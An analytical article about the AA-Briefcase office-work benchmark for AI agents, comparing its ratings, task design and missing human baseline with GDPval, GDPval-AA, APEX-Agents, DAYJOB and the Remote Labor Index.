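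Artificial Analysis could test whether looking at pages improves their presentation by running Fable 5 on all 91 tasks with and without the image tool and having the judges compare the results. This would be easy to set up, because Artificial Analysis already withholds the tool from models that don't support images. It could also instruct Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to inspect every page before submitting. If Fable 5's presentation got worse without the tool and Gemini's got better with the instruction, that would be strong evidence that looking at pages improves presentation.

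One run of each version would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. With 91 comparisons, chance could easily move the win rate by 10 percentage points in either direction. A true win rate of 64%, equal to 100 rating points, would probably be detectable. Detecting a rate of 57%, or 50 points, would take at least 200 comparisons, and therefore several runs.

The experiment should also track scores on checks unrelated to appearance, such as whether the overview gives Aurora's correct market share. These scores should stay about the same without the image tool, as long as the agent can still read the scanned files another way. If they fell as much as the presentation rating, removing the tool would be disrupting the agent's work more generally.

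## How the results compare with other tests of office work

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI and innovation, responded to AA-Briefcase on the day it came out. According to Blockchain.News' *AA Briefcase Benchmark Reveals Claude Leads, Costs* (2026), he noted Claude Fable 5's lead and the wide range of prices, and asked where the human comparison scores were.

Mollick had been much harsher about GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's other test of office work. gentic.news quotes him as saying that it "tells us nothing", because a single Gemini model judged other models' answers to public questions. AA-Briefcase avoids both problems, since its tasks are private and its judges come from three developers. But it launched without a human score, and Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have added one since. The top 15 entries in early December were all models.

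### What a human score would add

Fable 5, rated 1587, should win about 75% of matches against competent analysts if the same judges would place them at 1400, and about 23% if they would place them at 1800. Artificial Analysis has published nothing about AA-Briefcase that rules out either possibility, so Fable 5's rating doesn't show how it compares with competent analysts. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1811 in December.

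Fable 5 passed every check on 3% of the tasks, a result that is also hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. People overlook house rules and trust outdated spreadsheets too. The 3% would look respectable if experienced analysts got a perfect score on 10% of the tasks, but very poor if they did so on 80%. A human trial would also help to find bad checks, such as the public project's check on retail margins.

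Artificial Analysis may already have some of the material it needs to compare the models with people. Some later tasks come with reference versions of earlier work, and if people made those files, the judges could compare them with the models' submissions for the earlier tasks. The comparison would probably favor the people, since whoever made the files may have known where the traps were, but it would be much better than nothing.

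### GDPval and its human experts

OpenAI designed GDPval to compare models' work with that of human professionals. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and decides which is better or calls a tie. The full set has 1,320 tasks from nine sectors of the US economy.

When GDPval launched in September 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professionals' on 47% to 48% of the 220 public tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-4o managed about 12%. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. Part of Opus 4.1's lead came from better formatting, and GPT-5, which was second overall, did best on accuracy. The best models would surely do better now.

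GDPval tasks come with much more guidance than most office requests. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rival benchmark, reports that requests in GDPval's public set average 337 words and that three quarters of the tasks have at most one reference file. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 did worse when the request omitted where to find the data and how to approach the problem. An AA-Briefcase agent has to search hundreds of files for its data. If people cope better than models with scattered information, a model that matches professionals on GDPval could still be well behind them on AA-Briefcase.

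### When Artificial Analysis put experts at 1000

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but with models as judges. In June 2026, two days before AA-Briefcase launched, Artificial Analysis reset the GDPval-AA scale so that the human professionals' work was rated 1000. The table shows what three models' ratings implied, and where human experts would stand on AA-Briefcase if they trailed each model by the same number of points as on GDPval-AA.

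| Model | GDPval-AA rating, June 2026 | Expected win rate against experts | AA-Briefcase rating, June 2026 | Implied expert rating on AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99% | 1587 | 769 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 1638 | 98% | About 1356 | About 718 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1531 | 96% | 1159 | 628 |

A 99% win rate against experienced professionals is hard to take literally. Nine months earlier, human graders had preferred the professionals' work to the best model's on just over half of the tasks. Models had improved a lot by June, and GDPval-AA lets them browse the web and work for up to 250 turns. But the switch from human graders to language models may also have raised the win rate, if language models reward polish more than experts do.

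The way Artificial Analysis chooses matches could also affect the 99% figure. For GDPval-AA, it currently starts with a broad mix of pairings and then concentrates on models with similar ratings. If it did the same in June, Fable 5 would seldom have been compared directly with a human submission. The 99% would then be inferred mostly from a chain of results against models rated between the two, and small errors at each step can add up.

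The estimates in the last column of the table differ by as much as 141 points depending on which of the three models is used, which is a good reason not to borrow the human rating for AA-Briefcase. The calculation also assumes that professionals do no better, relative to models, when the facts are spread over hundreds of contradictory files. A human baseline would have to test that assumption.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the human reference point with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600, so Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 1866 doesn't show how the model compares with a person.

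### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from real freelance projects and measures the share that an agent can automate. Finley and colleagues cite a best result of 2.5% from the 2025 paper that introduced the index.

The 2.5% is far below GDPval's result of nearly half in the same year, even though both tests cover economically valuable work. GDPval's detailed requests probably explain some of the gap, and freelance projects may also involve different kinds of work. The 2.5% predates every model in AA-Briefcase's December top 15, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat any one of these tests as the definitive comparison between AI and human workers.

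### APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks are closer to AA-Briefcase in design, though neither ranks models against people. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of professionals act out 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting and law. Each team spent five to ten days on its project, with one member playing the client. The emails, messages and documents they produced became the files for 480 tasks, with an average of 166 files per project. This method is appealing because much of the mess in the archive comes from people doing the work.

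The tasks are smaller than AA-Briefcase's. In 88% of them the agent only has to reply with a message, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. An agent must meet every criterion to pass, but each task has only about four. In the original experiment the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 452 of the tasks, and Qwen4 Max was first on its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* page in late November, at 59.1%.

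Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task, which showed how consistently it succeeded. AA-Briefcase can't show this because it uses one attempt per task. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of its attempts. It succeeded at least once on 40.0% of the tasks but all eight times on only 11.0%, so it passed some attempts and failed others on 29.0% of the tasks.

To check the tasks and the time estimates, they also had experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch, choosing people who had not written or reviewed them. The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, and the exercise revealed a minor fault in 10% of the tasks. It could also have produced a human score.

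### DAYJOB

DAYJOB, from the data company Surge AI, has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks. The requests are short, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and they often don't mention the most important problem. In one finance task, somebody asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. A colleague entered a share price in rand when it was in South African cents, so a position worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

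GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors in those reports and recommended holding the reports back, but it missed the big error and wrote that there was no other reason for delay. As in AA-Briefcase, the answer was in the files, and the agent had to notice that two of them were inconsistent. One gave the currency as "ZAr", for cents, and the other as "ZAR", for rand.

To pass a DAYJOB task, an agent must meet every criterion, and a typical task has about 50. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Fable 5 passed 5.6% in healthcare and 9.0% in finance. The strict standard lowers pass rates a lot here too, since Opus 5.5 met at least 90% of the criteria on 62.4% of its healthcare attempts.

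These results suggest that the 3% share of tasks completed perfectly on AA-Briefcase is out of date. Opus 5.5 passed 4.4 times as often as Fable 5 in healthcare and 2.7 times as often in finance. If that share had grown by similar factors, it would now be between 8% and 13%. This is a rough guess, because the two tests have different tasks and rubrics.

DAYJOB also gives an idea of how long a human baseline for AA-Briefcase might take. Its finance tasks would take a professional an estimated 16.6 hours on average. If AA-Briefcase's tasks took 15 hours each, all 91 would take one person about eight months of full-time work. A fifth of them, the proportion that Vidgen and colleagues tried out, would take about seven weeks. That would give only a rough rating, but it should be enough to distinguish a rating near 1000 from one near 2000.

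### The tests side by side

| | AA-Briefcase | GDPval | GDPval-AA | APEX-Agents-AA | DAYJOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 91 | 1,320 | 220 | 452 | 130 |
| Input files | Hundreds per task | About 1 per task in the public set | About 1 per task | About 166 per project | 20 to 26 per task |
| Interaction | No one to ask, offline | One request, one submission | No one to ask, web access | No one to ask, simulated office apps | No one to ask, offline |
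| Grading | Model judges use a rubric and compare models | Experts compare with human work | Model judges compare submissions | Model judge, every criterion required | Model judge, every criterion required |
| Private tasks | All | All but 220 | None | None | 30 |
| Best score | 1811 | 47–48% at least as good as experts (2025) | 1866 | 59.1% | 24.7% healthcare, 23.9% finance |

The scores in the bottom row are not comparable with each other, and that includes the two ratings, which have different fixed points.

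### Do the tests rank models alike?

Nine models appear in the top 15 of both AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA in December. With each model at max effort, or at its only listed setting, the two orders have a rank correlation of 0.75, which is fairly good agreement (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). The correlation excludes models that did well on only one test, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which came eighth on AA-Briefcase but missed the top 15 on GDPval-AA.

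The tests differ more on the size of Anthropic's lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 10 points behind the leader on GDPval-AA, so it would be expected to win nearly half of their matches. On AA-Briefcase it is 139 points behind, so it would be expected to lose about 69% of them. The same three judge models make the comparisons in both tests, so a bias toward Claude's writing can't easily explain why the gap is larger on AA-Briefcase. More likely causes are AA-Briefcase's larger pool of files and its rubric, which GDPval-AA doesn't have.

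DAYJOB's results also largely match the AA-Briefcase ranking. Here are five models that were in both tests, with their AA-Briefcase ratings from July:

| Model | AA-Briefcase | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1720 | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 1501 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (max) | 1388 | 0.0% | 2.3% |

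Only Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol change places. GPT-6 Astra's results differ more strikingly between the two tests. It came second in both parts of DAYJOB, only 2.4 percentage points behind Opus 5.5 in finance, but in December it was outside the top 15 on AA-Briefcase, at least 143 points behind Opus 5.5. Some of this difference may arise because presentation was one of Astra's weaknesses on AA-Briefcase, and DAYJOB has no separate grade for appearance. Bias towards Claude is unlikely to explain Astra's good DAYJOB result, because the only judge there is Claude Opus 4.8.

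APEX-Agents-AA has the most surprising order. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3.5 Flash second, with 47.1%, although the model was about 720 points behind Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase at launch. One possible reason is that Artificial Analysis hasn't run all the newer Claude models on APEX-Agents-AA, which is not part of the Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.5 Flash may also do better on tasks where the answer is a single number, because they don't require good slide design and it did far more calculation than most models on AA-Briefcase.

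The nature of the tasks probably explains the result more than the choice of judge does. The judge for APEX-Agents-AA is also a Gemini model, but when Vidgen and colleagues tested it on 747 criteria, it agreed with experts 98.5% of the time. Because of the difference in tasks, someone who mostly needs figures looked up and recalculated should give APEX-Agents-AA more weight than AA-Briefcase.

### What four projects can represent

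AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from four projects, none of them in law, medicine or public administration, while GDPval covers 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis has chosen depth over breadth, which is practical because tasks in the same project can share a large pool of files. Building a separate pool for each of the 91 tasks would be far more expensive. Still, APEX-Agents has 33 projects and about 5,500 files, compared with nearly 2,000 files in AA-Briefcase, so a broader test of this kind is possible.

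Artificial Analysis describes the Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Briefcase, as primarily an English-language suite, so the ranking might not hold in an office that works in Japanese or one where emails switch between two languages.

The agent also works offline. Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search too, to keep their results reproducible. With search on, a model tested in December could find pages that did not exist when other models were tested in June. But analysts often look things up, and an agent gets no credit for being good at, for example, checking a competitor's prices online.

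The lack of colleagues could make agents look either worse or better than they would in an office. In the fund-report task, an agent might have settled the matter by asking whoever typed in the share prices. But real colleagues also answer late, misremember things and change their minds, and AA-Briefcase doesn't test whether an agent can cope with that. Finley et al. mention an earlier benchmark, TheAgentCompany, that includes simulated colleagues. But simulated colleagues may give two models different answers, which makes the comparison less fair.

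Artificial Analysis defends the realism of AA-Briefcase mainly by citing the careers of the people who wrote it. Its launch article also claims that the benchmark reflects more real-world complexity than other tests of office work, and then reports the low pass rates. Those rates show that the tasks are hard, but not that they are realistic. A better test of realism would be to ask analysts who had no part in the benchmark whether the projects resemble their own.

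Even a realistic set of tasks would cover only part of an office job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending 47% of their time on core activities, the kind of work these benchmarks imitate. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.
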